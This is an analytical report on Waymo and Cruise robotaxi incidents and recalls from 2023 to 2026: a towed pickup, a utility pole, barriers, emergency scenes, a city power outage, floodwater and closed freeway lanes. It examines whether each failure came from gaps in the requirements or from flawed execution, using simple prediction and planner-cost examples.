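On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were going slightly faster than the truck. Neither car was carrying a rider, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

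A towed vehicle normally lines up behind the one pulling it, but this pickup sat at an angle because it was facing backward and its front wheels, which were at the trailing end, were turned. On a straight road, rolling wheels have to point along the road. If they are turned 15 degrees from the truck's body, the body settles at 15 degrees to the road and stays there throughout the tow. On a truck 5 meters long, that puts the trailing end about 1.3 meters to one side.

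This arrangement defeats a common way of predicting motion, the kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a vehicle to one front wheel and one rear wheel. In the version in *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025), a vehicle's position (X, Y) depends on its speed v and on ψ, the direction in which its body points:

dX/dt = v · cos ψ

dY/dt = v · sin ψ

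The model assumes that the rear wheels do not steer, so a vehicle goes where it points. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 meters per second (22 mph) and sat at 15 degrees to the road. The model then gives it a sideways speed of

10 × sin 15° ≈ 2.6 meters per second,

when its true sideways speed was zero. After one second, the predicted position is off by more than the width of the truck.

The direction of the error may explain why the cars kept driving toward the pickup. Its trailing end hung out to the right of the tow truck, so its body pointed left along the direction of travel, out of the Waymo cars' lane. A model of this kind would have kept predicting that the pickup was about to clear the lane. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, only that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led to an incorrect prediction. Other prediction errors are possible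 with a truck that faces backward.

Waymo's prediction software is surely more elaborate than two equations. *Predicting trajectories of objects based on contextual information* (Ferguson, Silver and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo patent, describes identifying an object's heading and location, then using a map to generate its possible actions. The patent doesn't show what Waymo installed in its cars. But a learned predictor could pick up the same assumption, that vehicles move in the direction they point, from its training data, because nearly all vehicles in ordinary traffic do. Koopman said in ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* that a learned system often has "false confidence" when it meets something unlike its training examples.

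### Why the second car made the same mistake

Two cars with the same software respond to nearly the same scene in nearly the same way, so if the first hits an odd obstacle, the second is likely to hit it too. Human drivers' mistakes are largely independent, so it is very unlikely that two drivers would both hit it.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual defense is diversity, or giving the same job to systems built in different ways. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends it but warns that even separately developed programs tend to fail together more often than they would by chance. In a driverless car, one form of diversity would be a simple check that brakes for anything solid close ahead, whatever the prediction software expects it to do.

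The second collision is evidence that the software had a systematic weakness, because a momentary glitch would probably not have recurred minutes later in another car. The weakness was not necessarily a specification gap, since a trained network also tends to repeat its misjudgments.

Waymo kept its service running, though The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* suggests that a company might consider shutting down until it had a fix. Waymo began installing new software on December 20 and finished on January 12, 2024, 32 days after the collisions. The recall covered all 444 driverless-capable systems that had used the older software. NHTSA (2024) dates Waymo's report to February 13, though the posted form is dated February 16.

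### Was the towed truck a missing situation?

Waymo defined the defect by a configuration, a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and never falls in behind the towing vehicle, which suggests that the requirements omitted this situation. If the developers had assumed that towed vehicles straighten out, following the design perfectly would not have prevented the collisions. The industry knew about jointed vehicles. *Tracking articulated objects* (Das, Dobrev and colleagues, 2022), a patent assigned to Zoox, represents one as two segments that rotate about a pivot. But software could represent the pivot correctly and still predict that the rear segment will swing back into line.

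On the other reading, the car did not need to understand towing. It needed to slow down or move over, as it should for any slower vehicle partly in its lane, and Waymo must have required that. An editor at The Autopian similarly argues that situations like this come up on the roads every day and are not edge cases. The car could also have measured that the truck was not moving left.

"Performance failure" seems the better label if incidents are classified by how the car behaves toward a broad kind of object, though a lack of vehicles towed at an angle in the training data may well have caused the failure. Settling the question would require knowing how many such tows the training and test data contained, and whether any part of the design used a vehicle's orientation to predict its path. Neither has been published.

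Some evidence suggests that the fix was narrow. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists a video from May 13, 2024, four months after Waymo finished the update, in which one of its cars repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. The next month, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how the software accounts for normally stationary objects that are moving, such as those on a trailer. The December update could have worked as intended for a pickup towed at an angle and still not have covered a towed tree.

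### The pole and its damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving through an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. Wooden utility poles lined both sides of the alley. The poles stood level with the road rather than on a curb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*. The car hit a pole at 8 mph as it pulled over.

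In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

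Waymo did not define "damage score." The score is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do, which would let a car drive over leaves and plastic bags without braking.

### How a cost becomes a requirement

Many planners add up penalties for each candidate path and choose the path with the lowest total. *Planning by Simulation* (2024), a research paper unrelated to this crash, gives a full example with terms for speed, smoothness, hard braking and collision risk. It weights collision risk 14 times as heavily as speed. Its only justification for the weights is that they are "set by convention."

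A small invented example shows what such numbers do. Let the cost of a path be

C = M + p · D

where M is the cost of the maneuver itself (discomfort, delay, blocking others), p is the chance of hitting an object, and D is the object's damage score. The car can pull over to the edge of the alley, where a pole stands in the way, or stop short and partly block the alley.

| Damage score of the pole | Cost of pulling over to the edge (M = 1, p = 0.9) | Cost of stopping short (M = 6, p = 0) | Planner's choice |
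|---|---|---|---|
| 2, suitable for a cardboard box | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 6 | Pull over and hit the pole |
| 100 | 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 | 6 | Stop short |

The two paths score the same when D is 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6. If D is lower, the car will hit the object to avoid blocking the alley. Nobody wrote this rule down, but it follows from the numbers. The crash can happen even if the planner follows the rule perfectly and the perception system locates the pole to the centimeter.

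Developers can check for this before a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat planner costs as equivalent to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. They recommend finding the points at which a function scores different outcomes equally, like the 5.6 above, and comparing the risk at those points with the risk people would accept. They also recommend checking that the function ranks outcomes as people do. When they applied these two tests to published driving rewards, most failed. Those were research systems, so the result doesn't show how carefully Waymo chose its costs.

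*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not define safety in a form that developers can put into a reward function. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explicitly links costs to requirements by using a language model to turn a driving objective stated in words into weights from 0 to 10.

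The same arithmetic explains Waymo's other conditions. Suppose the penalty for crossing a hard road edge is 1,000. If the map had put such an edge in front of the pole, the total penalty for pulling over would have been 1,002.8, and the planner would have rejected that path despite the pole's low damage score. A trash can with a damage score of 20 beside the pole would also have kept the car away. Many poles stand behind curbs, so a score that was too low could go unnoticed for a long time. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles without a driver.

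### Was the pole a missing situation?

Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected systems between May 29 and June 3, 2024, to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added hard road edges near these objects to its map so that the map "meets Waymo specifications." Every car was using the new map by June 6.

That phrase suggests that a written requirement for the map already existed and the alley's map did not meet it, which would make the map error a performance failure. But Waymo could also have written or extended the specification after the crash, and the document's date would show whether it did.

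The damage score is harder to classify. If the design called for a high score and the perception system misjudged this one pole, the low score was a performance failure too. But Waymo may have given all poles a low score, or trained the scoring on data in which the car never had to avoid a pole because a curb always separated them. In either case, the requirement was wrong. The error would be a missing situation if nobody had considered poles in the roadway, and a missing response if somebody had.

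The public statements suggest a gap in the requirements. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that in certain situations the cars had "insufficient ability to avoid collisions with on-road narrow, permanent objects," which describes a class of objects rather than a single bad reading. The remedy is also described in terms of a class. This is weak evidence, because a company might describe a detection problem in the same words. The scores that the software gave to other poles before the crash would be much better evidence. If nearly all of them were high, the low score for the Phoenix pole was an isolated error.

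### Gates and chains

Eight days before the car hit the pole, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, 17 of them crashes. NHTSA named gates and chains, which are also thin and solid, among the objects the cars had hit.

A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, dated May 12, 2025. NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 4, 2022, and April 25, 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more between February 28 and December 11, 2024. Waymo began installing the remedy, a software release, on November 7, 2024, and had it in every car by December 26.

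These dates make the pole fix look too narrow. A gate across a driveway and a pole in an alley are both fixed objects that a car should never drive into, and at least one collision with a barrier came six months after the pole fix. If low damage scores also caused these collisions, Waymo corrected the score for one kind of object and left the others for later.

However, Waymo did not mention damage scores in the 2025 recall. It attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object or how the car responded. A chain is much thinner than a pole and may be hard to detect. A gate opens and closes, so a fixed edge on the map would be the wrong remedy. Waymo also wrote that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates before NHTSA began its investigation. The pole remedy was narrow, but the filings don't show that a broader version would have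 stopped the cars from hitting gates.

Waymo knew about gates and chains by 2024 and was working on them, so they were not a situation missing from its requirements then. They may have been one in December 2022, when the earliest collision NHTSA cited occurred. Waymo's wording is consistent with both performance failures in detection and missing responses. A breakdown of the 16 collisions by cause would show how many involved each. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, also cites wrongly ranked hazards, so that problem has recurred.

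NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then, the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

Waymo claimed only that its update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11467* (2025) records that, the same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance, then moved forward at about 2 mph and hit it. The car evidently detected the arm, since it stopped for it. It may have lost track of the arm while waiting, or it may have lacked an adequate rule for an arm that stays down.

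## Why do emergency scenes and police directions confuse robotaxis?

A police officer at an intersection can override a red light, send cars into a lane they would normally avoid, and reverse both instructions a minute later. Developers cannot list these instructions in advance because the officer makes them up to suit the scene.

Tandon and colleagues point out that firefighters, traffic guards and road workers can also take control of a street. Human drivers recognize them by uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades. A learned system has little to guide it in these scenes because the usual traffic rules no longer fully apply, and the scenes are rare in the driving data that might otherwise substitute for written rules.

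Gestures are harder to specify than signs. An officer may hold back one lane with a raised palm while waving another through, so the car has to work out whom each gesture is for and whether the person making it has any authority. A car that obeyed everyone who waved could be sent through a red light by a prankster, while one that obeyed only police uniforms would ignore a motorist trying to keep traffic away from a crash. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social behavior as well as a matter of rules, citing the freeway traffic break, in which patrol cars zigzag across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. Hogan had never heard of the maneuver before encountering one, but stayed back anyway. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo car looked for a way around a traffic break in November 2026.

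Even a car that recognizes an emergency scene can respond wrongly, because the right response depends on where the car is. If a fire hose lies across the road, the car should stop short of it. If the car is already in a lane that an ambulance needs, it should leave. A rule to stop when uncertain would keep the car off the hose but leave it blocking the ambulance. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi in Austin that stopped in the road near a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to the hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until responders steered it out of the way.

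### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators in August 2023 that her department had recorded about 55 cases of robotaxi interference so far that year. The city's transportation agency complained of cars that blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes and behaved unpredictably around responders. Its 2023 filing also describes repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes that held up buses, light rail and streetcars.

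Some robotaxis failed to stop when they should have. In June 2022, a Cruise car drove over a hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023, another approached hoses at a fire, and the crew broke one of its windows to make it stop. Tandon and colleagues tabulate testimony from a later legislative hearing, where witnesses said that driverless cars had gone through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and that one had driven away from police during a vehicle stop.

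That last behavior may not have been an error by the software's own standards. In a 2022 case from the same table, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on. The car moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. The software may have been moving the car to a safer place to stop. The officer could not have known that, and a human driver who did the same would seem to be fleeing.

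These reports show that the problem recurred, but its rate is unknown because nobody counted the emergency scenes that robotaxis passed without trouble. The reports also don't point to a single cause. Wires and hoses are thin, so a car may fail to detect them, which would be a performance failure. Blocking a fire station is different because the station is on the map, and the developers could have written a rule to keep its driveway clear.

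In the most serious crash of this kind, on the night of August 17, 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency. The car braked, but too late to avoid the collision, and the passenger went to the hospital with injuries that were not life-threatening. Cruise said that its car had detected the siren and had identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, but that buildings had hidden the truck until it was close. Cruise also said that the truck's path was harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light.

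Cruise's explanation presents the crash as a performance failure triggered by the blocked view. Cruise did not explain why the car failed to give way when it detected the siren. A siren means that a vehicle allowed to ignore traffic signals is nearby, and a cautious driver who hears one will hesitate at a green light until the source is clear. If Cruise's design required the car to see the truck before giving way, the design also lacked a response to sirens the car couldn't locate. Cruise did not publish what the software was supposed to do in that situation, which would settle the question. The day after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to cut its fleet by half while the agency investigated.

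### The power cut of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo had trouble with a situation that its requirements covered. On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went out along major streets, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road and made the traffic jams worse.

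Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Occasionally a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the San Francisco power failure. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that these requests spiked and that slow responses contributed to the congestion.

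At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its summary of a later city hearing. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the utility where the trouble began. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also made it slower to answer the hotline that responders call for help with a car.

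Some invented figures show how a sensible check can bring a fleet to a halt. Suppose that 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and that each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Together the workers can answer

20 × 120 = 2,400 requests per hour.

On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once per hour of driving. That makes 800 requests an hour, a third of what the workers can handle, so answers come quickly. Then the power fails. Each car now meets 20 dark signals per hour of driving and asks about one in five of them, which raises its rate from one request to five. If every car kept moving, the fleet would send

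800 × 5 = 4,000 requests per hour.

The workers cannot keep up, so cars stop and wait. The queue grows until few enough cars are still driving for the workers to match their requests:

2,400 / 5 = 480 cars driving, and 320 waiting.

Each stopped car waits eight minutes (320 / 2,400 of an hour) for an answer that takes half a minute to give. Many wait at intersections, where one stopped car can hold up several streams of traffic.

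Every car in this example behaves as designed, and the design is reasonable for any one dark signal. Requirements can therefore cover a situation when it occurs in one place but not when it occurs across a city. The missing requirements concern the service as a whole: how many cars may be waiting for help at once, and what a car should do if no answer comes. Staffing for 800 requests an hour is enough as long as cars need help at different times for different reasons. In a power cut, they all need help at once for the same reason, much as two Waymo cars in Phoenix both failed to handle the same oddly towed pickup.

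Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, which fits the shortage of remote workers. However, the software determined how often a car requested remote help and where it waited, so the operational and software causes are hard to separate.

Whether the outage exposed a specification gap depends on what Waymo had planned for. If Waymo had set a requirement for a surge this large but had too few people on shift, it failed to meet its own requirement. Its explanation suggests instead that the specification lacked a response to such a surge. The company said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. The checks were adequate for a small fleet but became inadequate as the fleet grew.

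City-scale power cuts are foreseeable in a city that plans for earthquakes, so it is hard to excuse their omission from the requirements by calling them too unusual, even though any requirement can look inadequate at city scale in hindsight.

Besides remote staffing, a car-by-car design left out the possibility that robotaxis would block each other. Stanford CIS, a law school research center, noted that images from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. If each car correctly follows a rule to wait until its path is clear, such a jam will never clear. Someone has to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

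During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Afterward it began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more context about regional outages, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. In the example above, if cars with outage information requested help at one dark signal in 20, each would send two requests per hour of driving. The fleet would then send 1,600 requests an hour, which the workers could handle. But people would check fewer of the cars' decisions on a night when the streets are unusually chaotic. Treating a dark signal as a four-way stop is also wrong when an officer has taken over the intersection, so a more decisive car has to be better at detecting the officer.

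### An officer disappears from view

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over how its cars handle manual traffic control, such as directions from a police officer. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that on November 19 Waymo filed both this recall and a separate one over closed freeway lanes. The manual traffic control recall followed a collision, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). A Waymo car had stopped at an officer's direction but did not stay stopped after something temporarily hid the officer from view.

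Waymo finished the update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Press accounts differ on the number of vehicles covered. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871.

The car seems to have read the gesture correctly, which is the part of the problem that researchers usually emphasize. The difficulty came afterward. A red light is still there when the car looks again, but an officer's signal lasts only a moment and remains binding after the arm comes down. Software can handle this in at least two ways. One is to wait only while the car can see someone signaling it to stop. The other is to remember the last instruction. If g(t) is the gesture that the car sees at time t, and s(t)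 is the instruction it follows, the second rule is

s(t) = g(t) if the car sees a gesture

s(t) = s(t − 1) if it sees none

Under the first rule, the car is free to go once a bus passes between it and the officer. Under the second, the car keeps waiting after the bus passes, but it also keeps waiting if the officer drives away. Developers therefore need to specify what ends an instruction. A time limit may expire while an ambulance is still crossing. The car can't rely on other cars moving, because the officer may have waved on only them. Asking a remote worker is safer, if one is available.

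Waymo has not published which rule its software followed, so it is uncertain whether the collision was a missing response or a performance failure. It was a missing response if the design had no provision for losing sight of the officer. This seems more likely because the reported description centers on that circumstance. It was a performance failure if the design called for the car to retain the instruction and the software lost it, for example by mistaking another person for the officer. In either case, the software dropped information it still needed, as Uber's did in Tempe and Cruise's did on 5th Street.

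Hogan lists other questions that a rule for obeying officers has to answer, such as what the car should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, or if a police detour leads onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to go. In the detour case, the requirement to obey the officer conflicts with the requirement to stay inside the operational design domain. Both are legitimate, so a bad choice by the car would be a case of unresolved priority. This conflict was a real possibility that month because California had just barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

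The update does not seem to have covered every way police close a road. On November 20, two weeks after Waymo completed it, one of the company's cars drove through police tape at a crash investigation in Phoenix, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). This is one report from a small local outlet, and tape is not a hand signal, so it doesn't show that the update failed at its stated purpose. But officers put up tape so they don't have to stand there signaling, and drivers are supposed to treat the two the same way.

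### Giving responders a way to reach the car

If cars are bad at interpreting responders, responders could communicate directly with the cars or their operators. Tandon and colleagues favor combining cars that understand gestures and spoken instructions with remote staff who can guide a car when it doesn't understand them. They also describe IEEE P3474, a draft standard for testing whether a vehicle behaves as people expect in set scenarios. Such tests could reveal that a car ignores officers, but only in scenarios that someone thought to include.

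A 2024 California law, AB 1777, introduces two more direct methods starting in July 2026. Driverless cars must carry a two-way voice link so that responders beside the car can talk to its remote operator. Officials can also send an electronic message that marks off an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

A voice link needs one conversation per car, and in a large emergency the worker may have hundreds of other requests waiting. A message about an area takes the same effort for one car or 800, so it works better in a city-wide failure. It would help less when an ambulance is already stuck behind a stationary robotaxi, because that car still has to find a way out. It also depends on a dispatcher who has time to draw the area's boundary, and on a secure channel, since a forged message could clear the streets of robotaxis.

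Neither method replaces gestures, because an officer who steps into an intersection for 20 seconds to let a fire engine through won't call a company or draw a boundary on a map. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal that regulators need to govern how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, and the outage supports that view more strongly than it supports any particular device. Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that they rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. Companies could reduce that burden cheaply by assigning some remote workers only to the responder hotline, so that an ambulance crew would not have to wait behind requests from 300 cars for help with traffic lights.

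## Why did Waymo cars enter floodwater and closed freeway lanes?

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit reached a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross, detected the water, slowed down and still drove in. This is a fairly clear case of a missing response. That spring, other Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and more did so in the fall, after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. These incidents are harder to classify because Waymo gave two causes for them and they recurred after the update.

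### The flooded road

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. In it, Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane. The perception software had therefore detected the water and flagged the lane as potentially untraversable. The car probably also had room to stop, since it had already begun to slow, and a car braking from 40 mph at 6 meters per second squared, the rate used in earlier examples, needs about 27 meters.

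The design seems to have lacked an adequate response to water that might be too deep to drive through. Slowing down is reasonable for many uncertain hazards because a slower collision does less damage, and it suits a shallow puddle, where the main danger is losing grip. But a car that enters deep water slowly can still stall or float. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the water's surface rather than its depth, so the system often can't determine whether the water is too deep, and its requirements have to cover what the car should do then.

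The failure could also be classified as an unresolved priority or a performance failure. The defect concerns only higher-speed roads, which suggests that the cars may already have stopped for floodwater on slower streets. If so, the designers may have made an exception for fast roads because a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind, which would make the failure an unresolved priority. If the design called for stopping and the software underestimated the danger of this particular water, it would be a performance failure. Waymo left the cause field blank, as it had in its earlier recall reports. Knowing what the cars were supposed to do on slower streets, and why fast roads were different, would help determine which classification fits.

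### Changing where the cars drive

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It called these restrictions "additional," so it evidently already had some for such conditions. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall.

This interim remedy shrinks the operational design domain without changing how the cars drive. Waymo could do that within hours, whereas a new driving behavior needs testing, partly because a car that stops on a fast road for every shiny patch of wet asphalt would also be dangerous. The restriction also means that the car doesn't have to judge the water's depth. Unlike the limits that Tesla described in its manual, the restriction is enforced, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and controls where it goes.

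The weakness is that somebody has to predict the flood, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. A car that reached that water would presumably still slow down and drive into it.

In May, Waymo was still developing a final remedy. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company that it had not described the remedy and had to file an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. On November 30, Rivers compared the flood recall to Waymo's later restrictions on freeway driving and mentioned no permanent fix.

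### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo's cars were already having trouble with freeway closures before the flood. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Crews had planned these closures, according to the amended recall report 26E035, dated July 2 and posted by NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures to make the fleet more aware of closures.

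On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked them as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving.

These 13 entries took place on only three dates. The recall report doesn't state whether cars that failed on the same day entered the same construction zone, but several probably did, so the count probably overstates how many different situations the software mishandled. The entries also show a danger peculiar to fleets, as the towed pickup in Phoenix did earlier, because several cars can make the same mistake at one closure and drive toward the same road crew.

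Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade said the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from police. His account may be imprecise because he was frightened, but it fits one of the two causes that Waymo gave.

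### Two causes in one sentence

In recall report 26E035, Waymo gave two causes joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it did not recognize the construction zone. These are different mistakes, because software that puts too much weight on other hazards may still have detected the lane closure.

Recognizing a closed lane is harder than detecting cones, because only the line of cones as a whole marks the lane as closed. The gap between two cones is often wide enough for a car, so software that treats cones only as obstacles will find a clear path between them into the closed lane. A planner that favors open space may even rate that lane as the safest part of the freeway because it has no traffic.

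Some invented numbers show how either mistake can produce the same behavior. Suppose that a truck is merging toward the car, and that the only free space is in a lane beyond a line of cones. Let c be the probability that the software assigns to the lane being closed, and K the penalty for driving in a closed lane. Let p be the chance of a collision if the car stays where it is, and H the penalty for that collision. The car enters the closed lane when

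c · K < p · H

If p is 0.06 and H is 1,000, staying costs 60. The car's choice then depends on c and K.

| Design | Probability that the lane is closed (c) | Penalty for a closed lane (K) | Cost of entering (c · K) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | Stay and brake |
| Weak recognition | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Enter |
| Wrong ranking | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Enter |

The two faulty designs look identical from the road, but an engineer with the car's logs could tell them apart by reading c and K, if the software represents them separately. Waymo's "and/or" may mean that different cars failed for different reasons, or that both mistakes contributed to the same incident.

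A heavier penalty can't fully make up for weak recognition. Raising K to 2,000 would keep the car with weak recognition out of the closed lane, because the expected penalty for entering would be 400. But the car would also avoid open lanes that it gave even a small chance of being closed. If one stray cone led it to assign an open lane a 5 percent chance of closure, the expected penalty for entering would be 100, and the car would stay in the truck's path. Better recognition avoids this trade-off because it raises c for closed lanes and lowers it for open ones.

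The Phoenix entries fall mainly under recognition, because the recall report describes cars that did not recognize the signs. They were performance failures if Waymo required its software to read ramp-closure signs and trained it on them, or a missing situation if Waymo had never considered such signs. In the Bay Area, the software wrongly ranked other hazards above the construction zone, which was an unresolved priority. Avoiding a truck and staying out of a work zone are both legitimate requirements, but a driver may sometimes have to break one. Swerving briefly past a cone to avoid a crash could be the right choice, but it doesn't justify continuing at speed among people on foot.

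### The June remedy

In its original report of June 17, also posted by NHTSA, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements for avoiding and detecting construction zones, plus "additional operational protocols." The July amendment lists six specific changes.

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | The car doesn't know that the lane is closed |
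| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | The car knows but gives something else more weight |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | The car is unsure, or has already entered |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | Police or other responders try to stop it there |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and reduce entries | The car approaches a closure that the company could have known about |
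| More remote assistance if a car enters a construction zone | The car needs help after entering |

The first two changes match the two causes in the recall report. Three of the others concern what the car does when it is or may be inside a zone, so Waymo also seems to have added responses that were missing or inadequate. Slowing down makes more sense here than it did in the flood, because speed is much of the danger near road workers and a slower car has more time to find out whether the lane is closed.

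The operational changes cover only planned construction. They seem to have been worth making, because in Phoenix the company could have learned about the closures before its cars reached the ramps. But no schedule includes a lane that police close after a crash, and construction crews may start late or move their cones, so the car still has to recognize such closures itself.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and had it in every driverless vehicle by June 29. The company says it began returning to freeways on June 25, but press accounts put the return in late July. Barmann reported on July 30 that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. Both dates could be right if Waymo resumed freeway driving in some markets before others.

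### October and November

According to Rivers, recall report 26E086 lists eight events between October 1 and November 6 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on November 9. Wilkins quotes the report as attributing the problem to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," but three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

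The word "exposure" suggests that the November update was meant at least partly to keep cars away from closures, perhaps by rerouting them, rather than to help them recognize closures better. If so, the cars' entries into a closed lane on November 9 show that this protection missed a closure. They also show that the recognition software, which Waymo had already improved in June, still could not reliably handle a coned-off lane.

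California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different date for what may be the same event. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV said that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. These could be the three cars that the recall report places on November 9, or they could be among the earlier eight. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. However, it also places the traffic-break incident in that week, while the DMV dates that incident to November 6, so KQED's timing is only approximate. The date matters because entries on November 5 would not be evidence about the update that Waymo made the next day. The recall report states that three entries followed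 the update.

The traffic break was on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get past the California Highway Patrol vehicles, before police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

In a traffic break, police close the road with their vehicles alone, without cones or signs, and the road beyond them may be completely clear. A planner that treats the police vehicles as slow traffic will look for a way around them, which is usually the right response to slow traffic. The attempt to pass was due to a specification gap if Waymo's software had no provision for police holding back a whole freeway, or a performance failure if it had one but didn't recognize the maneuver. Waymo has not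 published which was the case.

### California's order and the nationwide pause

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety," citing repeated entries into construction zones where workers and equipment were present. The department stressed that the latest incidents happened after the May 18 entries had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

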